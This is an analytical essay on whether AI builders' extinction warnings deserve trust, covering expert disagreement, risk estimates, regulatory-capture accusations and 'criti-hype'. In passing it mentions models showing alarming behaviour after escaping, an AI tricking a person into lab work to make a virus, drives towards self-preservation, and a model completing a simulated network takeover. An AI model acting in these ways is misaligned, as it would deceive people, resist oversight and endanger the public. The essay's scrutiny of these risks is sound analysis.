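After an accident, the company has the complete records, which can change what the accident seems to show. Noah Smith, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, complained in UW News' *Q&A* (2026) that people had heard about the beast escaping but "don't know enough about the cage". He pointed out that, in Anthropic's own later analysis, its models' alarming behaviour depended heavily on the tools and access they had been given. His colleague Franziska Roesner, an outsider with expertise in computer security,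 suggested a more ordinary explanation than a runaway machine. She thought the outcomes were unsurprising in complex systems that seemed to lack standard safeguards.

Finally, insiders hear what their colleagues believe. When Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he wrote that staff there understood the stakes well, whereas many at OpenAI had not "deeply internalized" them (quoted in CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*). His statement is useful evidence that Anthropic's staff are sincere, but much weaker evidence that their beliefs are accurate.

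Some outsiders get access, but the companies largely decide who. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. Anthropic had not shared its latest model with any security body outside the United States, according to CBS News.

Even builders with full access to their systems have large gaps in their knowledge. Pachocki wrote that it was becoming harder to understand exactly how capable the systems were, and Chan called the AI tools that investigators used to review the agents' records "super, super unreliable". Other gaps concern the world outside the AI laboratory. In one common scenario, an AI system designs a virus that kills everyone. Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor who also has a doctorate in microbiology, said in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that such a project would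 probably fail, because one misplaced step can ruin the process. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied in effect that the system could trick a person into doing the laboratory work. His reply explains how software could get physical work done, but experience of training language models does not settle Xing's point about the difficulty of the biology.

### "Greater than 10%"

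On 9 September 2026, the day after Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. Hubinger leads research at Anthropic on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. He added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning systems far more intelligent than humans. Financial Express notes that the estimate was his, not the company's, and that he considered the risk from current models low.

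His figure is a degree of belief, because there are no past extinctions caused by AI to count and no accepted way to calculate the risk. Some Manhattan Project scientists feared that a bomb might set the atmosphere alight and kill everyone, but they understood the physics well enough to work out an answer, as AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* explains. By one account, Compton was prepared to accept a risk of about three in a million, and the calculated risk came out slightly lower. Bethe later insisted that ignition was impossible. When a senator asked about the danger in 1945, Groves, the head of the project, replied that he had no personal knowledge of the subject and that his best advisers were not worried, in testimony reprinted by JF Ptak Science Books (2019). He had to take the specialists' word for it, but they had a calculation they could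 check.

AI researchers have no such method, and their estimates differ widely. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the probability of existential catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks it is effectively zero (Field, 2025, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*). In a survey cited by AI Impacts, the median researcher gave 5% to 10% for catastrophic outcomes such as extinction. Hubinger's number is therefore not extreme among researchers, but it is a stronger claim than the same percentage alone because he applied it to a single decade and to the death of every human being.

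Many critics object to giving percentages at all. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argues that most people who hear "10%" from the head of alignment science will take it for an expert estimate, although no field has a record of predicting such events. The newsletter Big Technology accepts that many of the speakers are sincere but calls the risk "completely unquantifiable" and the figures guesswork made to look mathematical. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told Scripps News that scientific claims must be open to disproof.

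These critics are right that the number has no more authority than the judgement behind it. They go too far if they mean nobody should estimate the risk. Governments have to decide how much precaution to take, and a decision to take none implies the risk is small. A number at least makes the disagreement visible. But a listener should not simply adopt Hubinger's number, because it combines his evidence with whatever he believed before he saw it.

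Speakers' estimates would be easier to assess if they showed how they reached them. An estimate like Hubinger's depends on at least three judgements: whether AI far more capable than humans will arrive within ten years, whether people would then fail to control it, and whether it would then kill everyone. To use invented numbers, someone who gives each step a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, arrives at 12.5%, while someone who gives each step 20% arrives at 0.8%. Laboratory access helps most with judging how soon such systems will arrive. It helps less with judging control, because nobody has yet tried to control such a system, and hardly at all with judging whether one could kill everyone.

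### Who gets treated as an expert

The science writer Philip Ball complains in an essay for Prospect that journalists reported Coxon's and Hubinger's claims with little scrutiny because they assumed that the people making the technology must know best. He quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who criticises "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". She thinks reporters too readily believe people in the industry, whether those people promise wonders or predict disaster, and ignore critics or treat them merely as sceptics. She wants many kinds of expertise to count. Questions about biology or computer security do call for other specialists, as Xing's and Roesner's comments show.

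Ball also challenges what AI researchers believe about minds. Hinton, for instance, suspects that current AI systems are conscious, and Ball writes that very few cognitive scientists agree. This is a good reason not to rely on Hinton about consciousness, but it has limited bearing on his warning, because a system does not need to be conscious to break into a computer network.

Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, goes further and claims that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators. He bases this partly on the field's poor record of prediction. In Prospect, he recalls that some researchers in the 1950s expected machines that could think like humans within a couple of decades, but a computer did not beat the world chess champion until 1997. That history is a reason to distrust confident timelines. To show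 that insiders are worse judges, however, Ball would need to compare their forecasts with those of informed outsiders over the same period. Groves's great knowledge misled him about the Soviet bomb, but the physicists who forecast it better were insiders too.

Insiders also disagree. After Coxon's resignation, the BBC asked people who had worked at OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind about the warnings. Some answered "Lol" and "Haaaaaa", according to *Jo të gjithë punonjësit e AI-së besojnë*, Mesazhi's Albanian summary of the BBC report. A former OpenAI employee who knew Coxon thought his fears were exaggerated because they lacked detail and evidence. Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, saw no real evidence that models would inevitably pursue goals that lead to human deaths.

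The laughter is weak evidence that the danger is small. Rishub Jain, who spent seven years at DeepMind and now runs a safety research company, explained that people were partly amused to see an old idea treated as news. He still thought there were real risks to prevent. But the sceptics' replies undermine Coxon's sweeping claim that "the people building AI" believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* reports that Coxon admitted specific scenarios were "very difficult to convey".

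The same split exists among the most eminent scientists. Hinton told the BBC's Newsnight that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable". LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, puts the risk near zero. A layperson cannot choose between them by credentials and has to look at exactly what they disagree about.

### Why experts disagree, and who becomes worried

Field surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, most of them academics. Their answers fell into two broad clusters. Some saw AI as a controllable tool, and tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch off a system that misbehaved, and that others overstated the catastrophic risks. Those who saw AI as a potentially uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control. Only 27%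 of all respondents thought that existing methods could produce AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists. Safety researchers were more likely to think so than academics or industry staff.

The clusters disagree less about what researchers should do. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, even though 43% thought people overstated those risks.

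Field also found that the least worried respondents knew least about the theory of AI safety, while the most worried knew slightly less about practical machine learning. One central idea of that theory, "instrumental convergence", is that advanced systems with different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. Field suggests that explaining such concepts better would make the debate more productive. It may, but the survey cannot show that learning them makes people worry, because people who already worry have more reason to read about them than people who find the whole subject implausible.

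Recruitment may strengthen this pattern. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council on risk, told Gulf News that doomsday arguments help the laboratories to "recruit certain types of folks". Selection can also weaken the pattern, because people who think the work is unacceptably dangerous may refuse to join or may leave early.

Circumstances can also affect who objects after everyone has joined. In 1945 dissent was concentrated in Chicago, although Los Alamos knew far more about the bomb. The Chicago scientists had time to think because their main task was over. They were also prompted by a briefing on 2 June, when Compton told them about the deliberations of the government committee considering how to use the bomb. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes the "flurry of activity" that followed. Many people at Los Alamos were still busy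 finishing the weapon, so the relative quiet there is not good evidence that they had considered the Chicago scientists' view and judged it wrong.

In AI, the people who have the most time to think about catastrophe are often those employed to study it. Respondents to Field's survey rated, from 1 to 5, how strongly they agreed that people overstate catastrophic risks. Safety researchers averaged 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for industry staff. But the survey included at most about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship in Cambridge. Only a tenth of the people Field contacted replied, so those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject.

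## Whether builders gain from the rules they ask for

Builders may know more than outsiders and still have self-interested reasons to warn about their technology. When the head of an AI company asks for regulation, some critics suspect regulatory capture, in which regulated firms shape the rules to their own advantage. This suspicion is reasonable because companies in other industries have profited from rules that seemed to restrict them.

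### How a warning could lead to profit

The argument is that a warning makes voters and legislators want rules, and complying with those rules takes lawyers, test engineers and auditors, whose cost depends little on the size of the company. To use invented figures, if compliance costs $20 million a year, a company with revenue of $10 billion spends 0.2% of its revenue on compliance, while one with revenue of $40 million spends 50%. Some small competitors therefore give up or never start, and the large company wins their customers.

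The large company has to pay as well, so it comes out ahead only if

gain from weaker competition > cost of compliance + profit lost to delayed or forbidden products

A company may benefit from a rule that demands only paperwork, even if the rule weakens its competition only slightly. But if a rule allows a regulator to hold back the company's best model for months, the gain from weaker competition has to be very large to make up for the delay. The accusation of regulatory capture is therefore most plausible for rules that are tedious but do not slow the leading companies down.

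California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a bill on AI audits, quotes a June essay in which Amodei asked for mandatory testing of frontier models, patterned on aviation safety. He wanted the government to be able to block or reverse a model's release. Such a rule would hurt developers of open models, which anyone can download and run, more than developers of closed ones, even if they were equally rich. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall copies that thousands of people have already downloaded.

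*Bootleggers and Baptists*, by the economist Bruce Yandle, is the best-known account of how moral and commercial motives combine. Yandle reviewed proposed regulations for the American government in the 1970s, and was surprised to find that industry representatives did not always oppose costly rules and were occasionally afraid he would get rid of them. In 1983 he explained this using laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws because they disapprove of drinking, and bootleggers support them because they can sell more when legal sellers are shut. The Baptists supply a respectable reason for a law that also enriches the bootleggers. Yandle later called his theory "crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*.

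The theory helps explain why a law gets support, but it doesn't show whether the law is good, since the Baptists may be right about alcohol. In the theory, different people have the two motives, whereas critics of Anthropic think a single company has both.

### Sacks and Clark

The most prominent accusation followed a talk by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy. Clark (2025), in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, compared humanity to a child who turns on the bedroom light and finds that the frightening shapes are real creatures. He said he was "deeply afraid", partly because he could see AI systems beginning to help design their successors.

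Clark published the talk on 13 October 2025. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's chief adviser on AI, replied on X the next day that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Sacks also said the company was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging start-ups, Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

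Clark's talk is poor evidence for the charge. He urged the public to force AI companies, including his own, to share economic data, monitor their products' effects on mental health and children, and publish details about misaligned systems. He proposed no licence or compulsory test, and the disclosure he asked for is cheap and would keep out few competitors. But he also observed that a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things", and a suspicious reader could see disclosure as a first step towards heavier rules.

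Several of the people who took sides had interests of their own. Reid Hoffman, who called Anthropic "one of the good guys", is a partner in a firm that had invested in it. Elon Musk, who endorsed Sacks in a single word, runs a competing laboratory. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports both remarks, along with a complaint from Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, about an "AI safety industrial complex". Anyone who discounts what Clark says because of his employer has to discount what most of these people say too.

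A week later, Amodei replied in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025) that harming start-ups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers. This reasoning applies to start-ups that build products on Anthropic's models, but not to those that hope to train competing models, which are the ones a capture strategy would target.

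The quarrel resumed in August 2026, after Sacks had left his White House post. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, reports that Sacks repeated the charge on a podcast and Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies while helping smaller ones. Sacks wrote that a regulator would become "a DMV for AI", like the state offices that license American drivers, with long queues of models waiting for approval. Kahn took Amodei's side. He granted that large restaurant chains probably find food-safety rules easier to follow than small restaurants do, but noted that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants.

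The comparison with restaurants shows that rules can favour large firms without ending competition, but training a frontier model costs far more than opening a restaurant. Amodei acknowledges that the cost of computing already concentrates the industry. If few newcomers can afford to enter, regulation can't drive many out. The competitors most at risk are probably the weaker frontier laboratories and the makers of capable open models.

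### What the laboratories did about actual bills

A company that wants regulatory capture would probably support burdensome laws, so its response to particular bills is better evidence of its aims than its general statements.

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to adopt safety protocols. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, although Altman had told the Senate the year before that powerful models should need a government licence. Anthropic first asked for changes. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) reports that the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, revised it partly on Anthropic's advice, and that the new version dropped a planned government oversight committee. Amodei then gave the bill qualified support, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed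 it. In KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*, Amodei recalled "mixed feelings" about the bill because he feared its precise tests would soon be out of date.

Anthropic helped make the rules lighter, so this episode does not fit the charge that it wanted heavy rules to crush small competitors. The episode could fit another kind of regulatory capture, in which a company accepts regulation and then removes the parts that would bind it most. Anthropic may also simply have given good advice, because a rigid test of a fast-changing technology may well become useless.

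The following year Wiener tried again with SB 53. According to Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025), Anthropic was the only major AI company to support it publicly. The law requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents. It also protects whistleblowers and includes a civil penalty, according to the office of the Governor of California (2025). Amodei says that the law exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic proposed an early version of the exemption. Anthropic's revenue was then running at $7 billion a year, fourteen times the threshold.

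The exemption is a good answer to the claim that Anthropic wanted to burden start-ups, but it does not remove every commercial advantage. Anthropic already had a published safety policy, so the law mostly required it to keep doing what it was doing, while any large competitor with vaguer policies had to make them more specific. Amodei acknowledged another motive when he told KQED that Anthropic did not want to stifle competition "or even just be accused of stifling competition".

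OpenAI had argued for national rules instead of state ones. After Newsom signed SB 53, a spokesperson told SiliconANGLE (2025) that the law was a path towards "harmonization with the federal government" if California implemented it correctly. A national standard can be strict or weak, so a company's preference for one reveals little until the company says what it should contain. A company's position on federal pre-emption without a standard is easier to interpret. In 2025 Congress considered banning state AI laws for ten years without putting federal rules in their place. Anthropic opposed the ban, and the Senate rejected it by 99 votes to 1.

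In 2026 California passed two linked laws on auditing. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations to assess AI systems, and AB 1405, as CIO Dive explains, creates a state register of AI auditors. Safety groups supported SB 813 and technology trade associations opposed it. The framework was voluntary by the time Newsom signed the bill, according to Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. Auditors may gain more business from these laws than any laboratory will.

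| Measure | Who carries the burden | Who took which side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | Developers of the most expensive models | OpenAI, Google and Meta against; Anthropic obtained changes, then gave qualified support | Vetoed |
| SB 53, California, 2025 | Mainly frontier developers with revenue of $500 million or more | Anthropic for; OpenAI preferred national rules | Signed |
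| Ten-year ban on state AI laws, Congress, 2025 | Nobody in the industry, since it would have lifted duties | Trump administration for; Anthropic against | Rejected by the Senate |
| SB 813 and AB 1405, California, 2026 | Auditors who register; developers only if they choose an assessment | Safety groups for SB 813; technology trade associations against | Signed |

On this record, the capture charge does not describe the industry as a whole, because most large companies resisted the rules they were supposed to want. The charge could still apply to Anthropic, which has asked for more demanding rules over time. In 2024 the company thought compulsory outside testing should develop gradually. By June 2026 Amodei wanted binding tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. Anthropic could also afford much more by then, since Kahn puts its annual revenue at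 $65 billion in August.

It is harder to tell whether Anthropic would gain from the waiting period Amodei proposed in November for much more capable models. The delay could protect a leading company from being overtaken, but it could also give slower competitors two or three months to catch up. The effect depends on who is ahead when the rule applies, and no company can be sure of that when it asks for the law.

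### The political money

Companies and donors have paid for campaigns on both sides. Super PACs, American political committees that can raise unlimited sums, have become one of the industry's main ways to fight regulation. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that super PACs backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology figures close to President Trump call safety campaigners "doomers" and accuse them of promoting rules that favour Anthropic. Sacks recently started his own super PAC. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, a study of the industry's influence on government by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, mentions pledges of tens of millions of dollars from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg.

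Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Wealthy donors had already spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade to persuade elite institutions that AI could threaten human survival. Some of that money now pays for popular videos. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on such risks, planned to spend $100,000 a month on them.

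Two of the movement's most influential donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, were also early investors in Anthropic. Their case is closer to Yandle's model than Clark's talk is, because they funded the moral campaign and also invested in a company that might benefit from it. They may have invested because they were worried about safety, and The Philadelphia Inquirer does not report that they directed the campaigns for profit. Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, denies that safety advocates raise the alarm to help the laboratories, but he sees a real risk that many of them are "too cozy" with the companies and too reluctant to propose measures that would really hurt those companies. Where that happens, commercial ties distort advocates' proposed remedies more than their warnings.

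### What a study of capture found

Birhane and colleagues studied how AI companies influence the governments that regulate them. They drew on earlier research and ten months of weekly discussions to list 27 mechanisms, ranging from lobbying and political donations to retaliation against whistleblowers. They then looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles. Researchers had collected 25 themselves, and the other 75 were Reuters reports from three periods around international AI summits between October 2023 and March 2025.

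Two team members read each article separately, then discussed their differences until they agreed. Before the discussion, they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles and had none in common for 35. The agreed results contain 249 instances. The most common kinds were attempts to shape public debate and the evasion of existing laws on matters such as privacy, copyright and competition.

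The team also recorded arguments justifying industry influence, which appeared in 49 articles and fell into 11 groups. The most common argument was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16% of all articles, followed by complaints about red tape, in 15%. Appeals to the national interest and to competitiveness were also common. None of the 11 groups consists of warnings that AI is dangerous. The list of mechanisms includes playing down risks but has no separate entry for exaggerating them.

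These results suggest that companies seeking influence usually ask for fewer rules and talk about prosperity, but they do not disprove Sacks's charge. The sample leaves out the last months of California's fight over SB 1047 in 2024, and it ends before SB 53 became law. It also depends heavily on what journalists report. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles the researchers had collected, but only 3% of the Reuters ones. Birhane and colleagues say that they did not measure how much capture occurs or whether any mechanism changed a law.

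### Whether Big Tech wanted the alarm

For years, most chief executives of the big technology companies played down the risk of extinction from AI, and the loudest corporate warnings came from smaller, specialised laboratories. This counts against a broader version of the charge, which holds that the big companies created talk of extinction to put off rules against present harms. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of AI with general human-level abilities. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI companies depend on, compared the technology to a microwave oven.

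This is a strong objection to the idea of an industry-wide plan, but it leaves open what a particular company wanted. Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and by 2024 he was publishing essays that did not mention extinction. He could have used fear to attract support and dropped it when regulation came near, but he could also have become less worried as he watched the technology develop, or given in to investors.

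Neither regulatory capture nor steady conviction easily explains his later warnings. The contrast between companies has also faded since Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned in November 2026 about losing control of AI. By then Meta was training frontier models, so a warning from its leaders needs the same scrutiny as one from Anthropic's.

### What the atomic scientists stood to gain

Atomic scientists could not have profited from regulation the way an AI company might, because the government owned the bombs and the factories and had no domestic competitors. But they still had interests at stake. The May–Johnson bill of October 1945, which the War Department supported, would have given the armed forces a large role in atomic energy and set heavy penalties for breaches of secrecy. Under a civilian commission, physicists could expect more freedom to publish and to talk to foreign colleagues,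 as well as influence in Washington that few of them had enjoyed before the war.

Freedom from secrecy explains the scientists' preference for a civilian commission better than research money does. They wanted public money too, but the armed forces were already paying for much university physics by 1946, so a scientist who cared only about budgets had little reason to fight the Army. Scientists would have wanted freedom from secrecy whether or not an arms race was coming, so their support for a civilian commission is weak evidence of the danger. Their support for international control is stronger evidence, because a serious agreement could have shrunk the laboratories where many of them had built their reputations.

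Szilard came closest to having a commercial stake. He applied for a British patent on the nuclear chain reaction in 1934, and a 1944 American application for the reactor named him and Enrico Fermi as the inventors. But during the war, after a long dispute with the Army over payment, Szilard transferred his rights to the government. The Atomic Energy Commission owned the reactor patent when it was granted in 1955. The dispute shows that he was not indifferent to money, but he had no royalties to protect when he campaigned.

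The chemical company DuPont, which built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford, took a fee of one dollar above its costs. Critics had called it a merchant of death for the profits it made on explosives in the First World War, and its managers wanted to avoid the same accusation. DuPont gave no public warning, but its fee is an example of how a company can answer a suspicion of profiteering by giving up the profit.

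No frontier laboratory has gone nearly as far. Anthropic refuses to sell to companies under Chinese control, which Amodei says costs it significant revenue, but it remains a very large business. The journalist Derek Thompson asked Clark why private firms should be allowed to build AI for profit, given that Anthropic had compared it to nuclear weapons. Clark replied that AI was more like a factory that makes both cars and nuclear weapons at the same time, and that society had to decide how to govern such factories. His answer explains why a ban would sacrifice AI's benefits, but it does not resolve the conflict of interest.

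The best-known attacks on the atomic scientists concerned their loyalty and political judgement more than their financial interests. In 1948 the House Un-American Activities Committee called Edward Condon, a physicist who had advised the senators drafting the law on civilian control, "one of the weakest links in our atomic security". Such an attack does not address a forecast about Soviet bombs, just as the charge of regulatory capture does not address a forecast about AI.

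In the earlier arithmetic, a warning from a speaker who profits from alarm moved the listener's estimate from 10% to about 14%. Suppose the listener learns that the proposed rules would cost the speaker a lot, and so lowers the chance that the speaker would warn without believing the warning from 0.5 to 0.2. The same warning then moves the estimate to about 20%. If the listener decides that the company would have given the warning in any case, the estimate stays at 10%. It doesn't fall further, because a motive to warn regardless of the facts is no evidence about the facts. Even if Sacks is entirely right about Anthropic's strategy, a listener has no more reason to think AI is safe than before Clark spoke.

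## The charge that alarm is a form of advertising

Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear to obtain regulation. Other critics think the fear benefits AI companies even if no law passes. They argue that calling a product dangerous implies that it is powerful, and that a powerful product attracts customers, investors and journalists. A manager who hears that AI could overwhelm governments may conclude that her firm needs it.

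Jones (2026) called the warnings that followed Coxon's resignation "self-promotion masquerading as self-criticism" in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an article for Pull the Plug, a British movement against the harms of AI. He complained that journalists had repeated the warnings without asking for evidence, and wrote that most companies would pay a high price for a tenth of the coverage. When someone announces a new catastrophe, he wrote, he no longer knows whether it is real or whether "an IPO lurks around the corner" (an initial public offering, a company's first sale of shares to the public).

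### What "criti-hype" means

Jones's word for this is "criti-hype". Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined it in a 2021 essay, *You're Doing It Wrong*. He complained that critics, mainly academics, journalists and documentary makers, believe a company's boasts about its technology and change only the moral, so that a wonderful revolution becomes a terrible one. Belshaw, in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, cites an example from the writer Cory Doctorow. Meta tells investors that it is extraordinarily good at making people buy things, so a critic who warns that Meta has built a mind-control ray is repeating the sales pitch.

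Vinsel objected that such criticism spreads false beliefs about what technology can do and draws attention away from duller problems that already exist. He borrowed the historian David Brock's phrase "wishful worries" for problems that it would almost be nice to have. A professor with no shares and no product can produce criti-hype in good faith by believing a press release.

In their 2025 book *The AI Con*, Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who used to work at Google, argue that people who promise AI will save the world and people who fear it will end it both assume the technology is enormously powerful and bound to arrive. In Bender and Hanna's view, both groups distract the public from what companies are doing now to workers, artists and people subject to automated decisions.

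By the autumn of 2026, the term "criti-hype" had shifted from describing critics to describing companies. Jones defines it as hyperbolic self-criticism that promotes the power of technology, which makes the motive part of the definition. Vice had already moved toward this meaning when it introduced a podcast with Vinsel by remarking that people say a technology could ruin us all "when they're selling something". This broader use can mislead, because showing that a claim about AI is inflated does not show that anyone inflated it to make a sale.

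### Motive and exaggeration are separate charges

The advertising charge usually combines two claims: that the speaker wants publicity and that the speaker overstates what the technology can do. Either claim can be true without the other. For example, a carmaker that advertises a top speed of 200 miles an hour wants to sell cars, but the car may well go that fast.

Internal messages, the timing of announcements and a record of who profited could reveal why a builder gave a warning, but only tests of the technology can reveal whether the warning was exaggerated. If the tests are sound, it doesn't matter who asked for publicity. Amodei drew roughly this distinction when he answered the charge on television in November 2025. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* reported that some people in Silicon Valley were saying he overhyped the risks to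 help Anthropic's business. He replied that his concerns were genuine, that people could verify some of them already, and that others would depend on the future.

Jones accepts that a rogue AI building biological weapons or attacking critical infrastructure is a serious risk, but objects that constant hyperbole makes people less able to recognise it. His argument is therefore more about motive and tone than about capability, although he also writes that there is no evidence for recursive self-improvement.

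### GPT-2 and the boy who cried wolf

The usual example of a false alarm is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. It had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and could continue text more fluently than earlier systems. OpenAI published only a much smaller version, saying that people might use the full model to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online or automate spam. It called the decision an experiment that might turn out to be wrong. Journalists reduced this in headlines to the claim that the model was "too dangerous to release".

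OpenAI then released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, when it reported seeing no strong evidence of misuse. By then two graduates of Brown University had reproduced the full model, using about $50,000 of cloud computing. GPT-2 looks harmless compared with later models, and people still cite it when a laboratory holds something back.

The critics are largely right about capability. The full model often became incoherent after a few paragraphs, and no wave of machine-written propaganda followed its release. However, OpenAI had named some ordinary kinds of abuse as possibilities, not predicted a catastrophe, and it delayed the release for nine months to look for signs of them. Those abuses came later, with better models. It is unclear what the episode shows about motive. OpenAI got a lot of publicity, and a month after the announcement it set up a profit-making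 arm to raise money. But a company that only wanted attention could also have let everyone try the model, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT in 2022.

Each false alarm should lower a listener's trust, and the drop should be larger the more likely the speaker said the disaster was. Suppose a speaker puts the chance of a disaster at 10%, and a listener is unsure whether it is 10% or only 1%. If the disaster does not happen, the odds in favour of the speaker's figure fall by only about a tenth, because that outcome had a 90% chance on the speaker's figure and a 99% chance on the lower one. After ten separate warnings of this kind and no disaster, the odds have fallen by about 60%. If the speaker had instead put the chance at 90%, the first false alarm would have cut the odds nearly tenfold.

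Applying the crying-wolf objection fairly requires recording who predicted what, and by when. In 2023 Hinton expected AI more intelligent than people within five to 20 years, so it is too early to call that forecast a failure. Jones's list of broken promises includes Bill Gates saying in 2004 that spam would be gone in two years, and Mark Zuckerberg's vision of people working and shopping in a virtual world. Those are good reasons to doubt technology executives' promises, but weak grounds for doubting Hinton or Coxon, who made neither prediction.

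The objection applies better to a speaker who keeps implying that disaster is close without giving a date. Such a person can never be proved wrong, and listeners are right to give the warnings less weight each time. In late 2024, the journalist Kevin Roose observed that people were discounting the predictions because companies kept releasing new systems and the world did not end.

### Claude Mythos Preview

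In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to release it to the public. The company said the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It gave access to a limited group of technology companies and other organisations that maintain important software, so they could repair their systems before attackers had anything comparable.

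At about the same time, Amodei repeated his warning that AI could cause a "serious employment crisis". Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* reports that Altman called this sort of message "fear-based marketing" and added that doomerism had not helped. Altman was not a neutral observer, since his company competes with Anthropic for corporate customers and he had himself signed the 2023 statement on extinction.

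What he said has some merit. A restricted release makes a product look scarce and powerful, and the organisations that got Mythos Preview first were the kind that spend heavily on AI. Anthropic would have had these advantages whether or not the model was dangerous.

This time, outsiders could check the claim about capability. Britain's AI Security Institute, which has no stake in Anthropic's sales, published its own tests of Mythos Preview that month. One test was a 32-step takeover of a simulated company network, from first reconnaissance to full control. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

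The institute also pointed out that nobody was defending the simulated network and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms, so the result did not show that it could break into a well-guarded system. The tests support Anthropic's claim that the model was unusually good at hacking, but they don't establish how much damage a public release would have done, which is the judgement Anthropic based the restriction on.

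### Whether alarm is good for business

The main reply to this charge is that the warnings would be bad advertising. The newsletter Big Technology argues that warnings of extinction, if they are marketing, are "a massive failure" because they encourage politicians to demand hearings and pauses just when the laboratories need rapid growth to justify their valuations and sell their shares.

Events in September fit this argument. Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months, and his posts drew 142 million views on X, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Within two days, Senator Chris Murphy described a "blind race to build a death machine first", and Ted Cruz, who had been among the strongest advocates of racing China, said AI needed guardrails. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026), an unsigned article on a site run by a marketing firm, considers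 the theory that the resignation was a stunt to promote the share sale, but argues that no bank preparing such a sale would want the client's head of alignment science to announce, weeks beforehand, that there is no plan for controlling superintelligence.

Opposition to data centres is weaker support for the reply. Local and state resistance blocked or delayed 48 projects worth more than $150 billion in 2025, according to a CNBC count cited by Axios. But the resistance began well before Coxon spoke, and most of it concerned electricity bills, water and land, which people can worry about without believing that AI will kill them.

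The reply also leaves a gap, because the benefits and costs of alarm do not necessarily fall on the same company. If Anthropic warns more than its competitors do, and customers come to see it as the responsible choice, it gains those customers, while any backlash hits the whole industry. A warning could therefore benefit the company that gives it while harming AI companies as a group. The Associated Press comes close to this view in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, carried by Boston 25 News, noting that Anthropic courts business customers by emphasising safety and that AI's great risk combined with its great potential is "in some ways" the company's main selling point.

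The advertising charge is about what companies say, and it fits individual employees badly. Coxon accused his own employer, and he wrote that his resignation was not a marketing stunt. Big Technology acknowledges that a public resignation can bring book deals and podcast appearances, but those rewards go to the person who left rather than the company.

### The warning in the offering document

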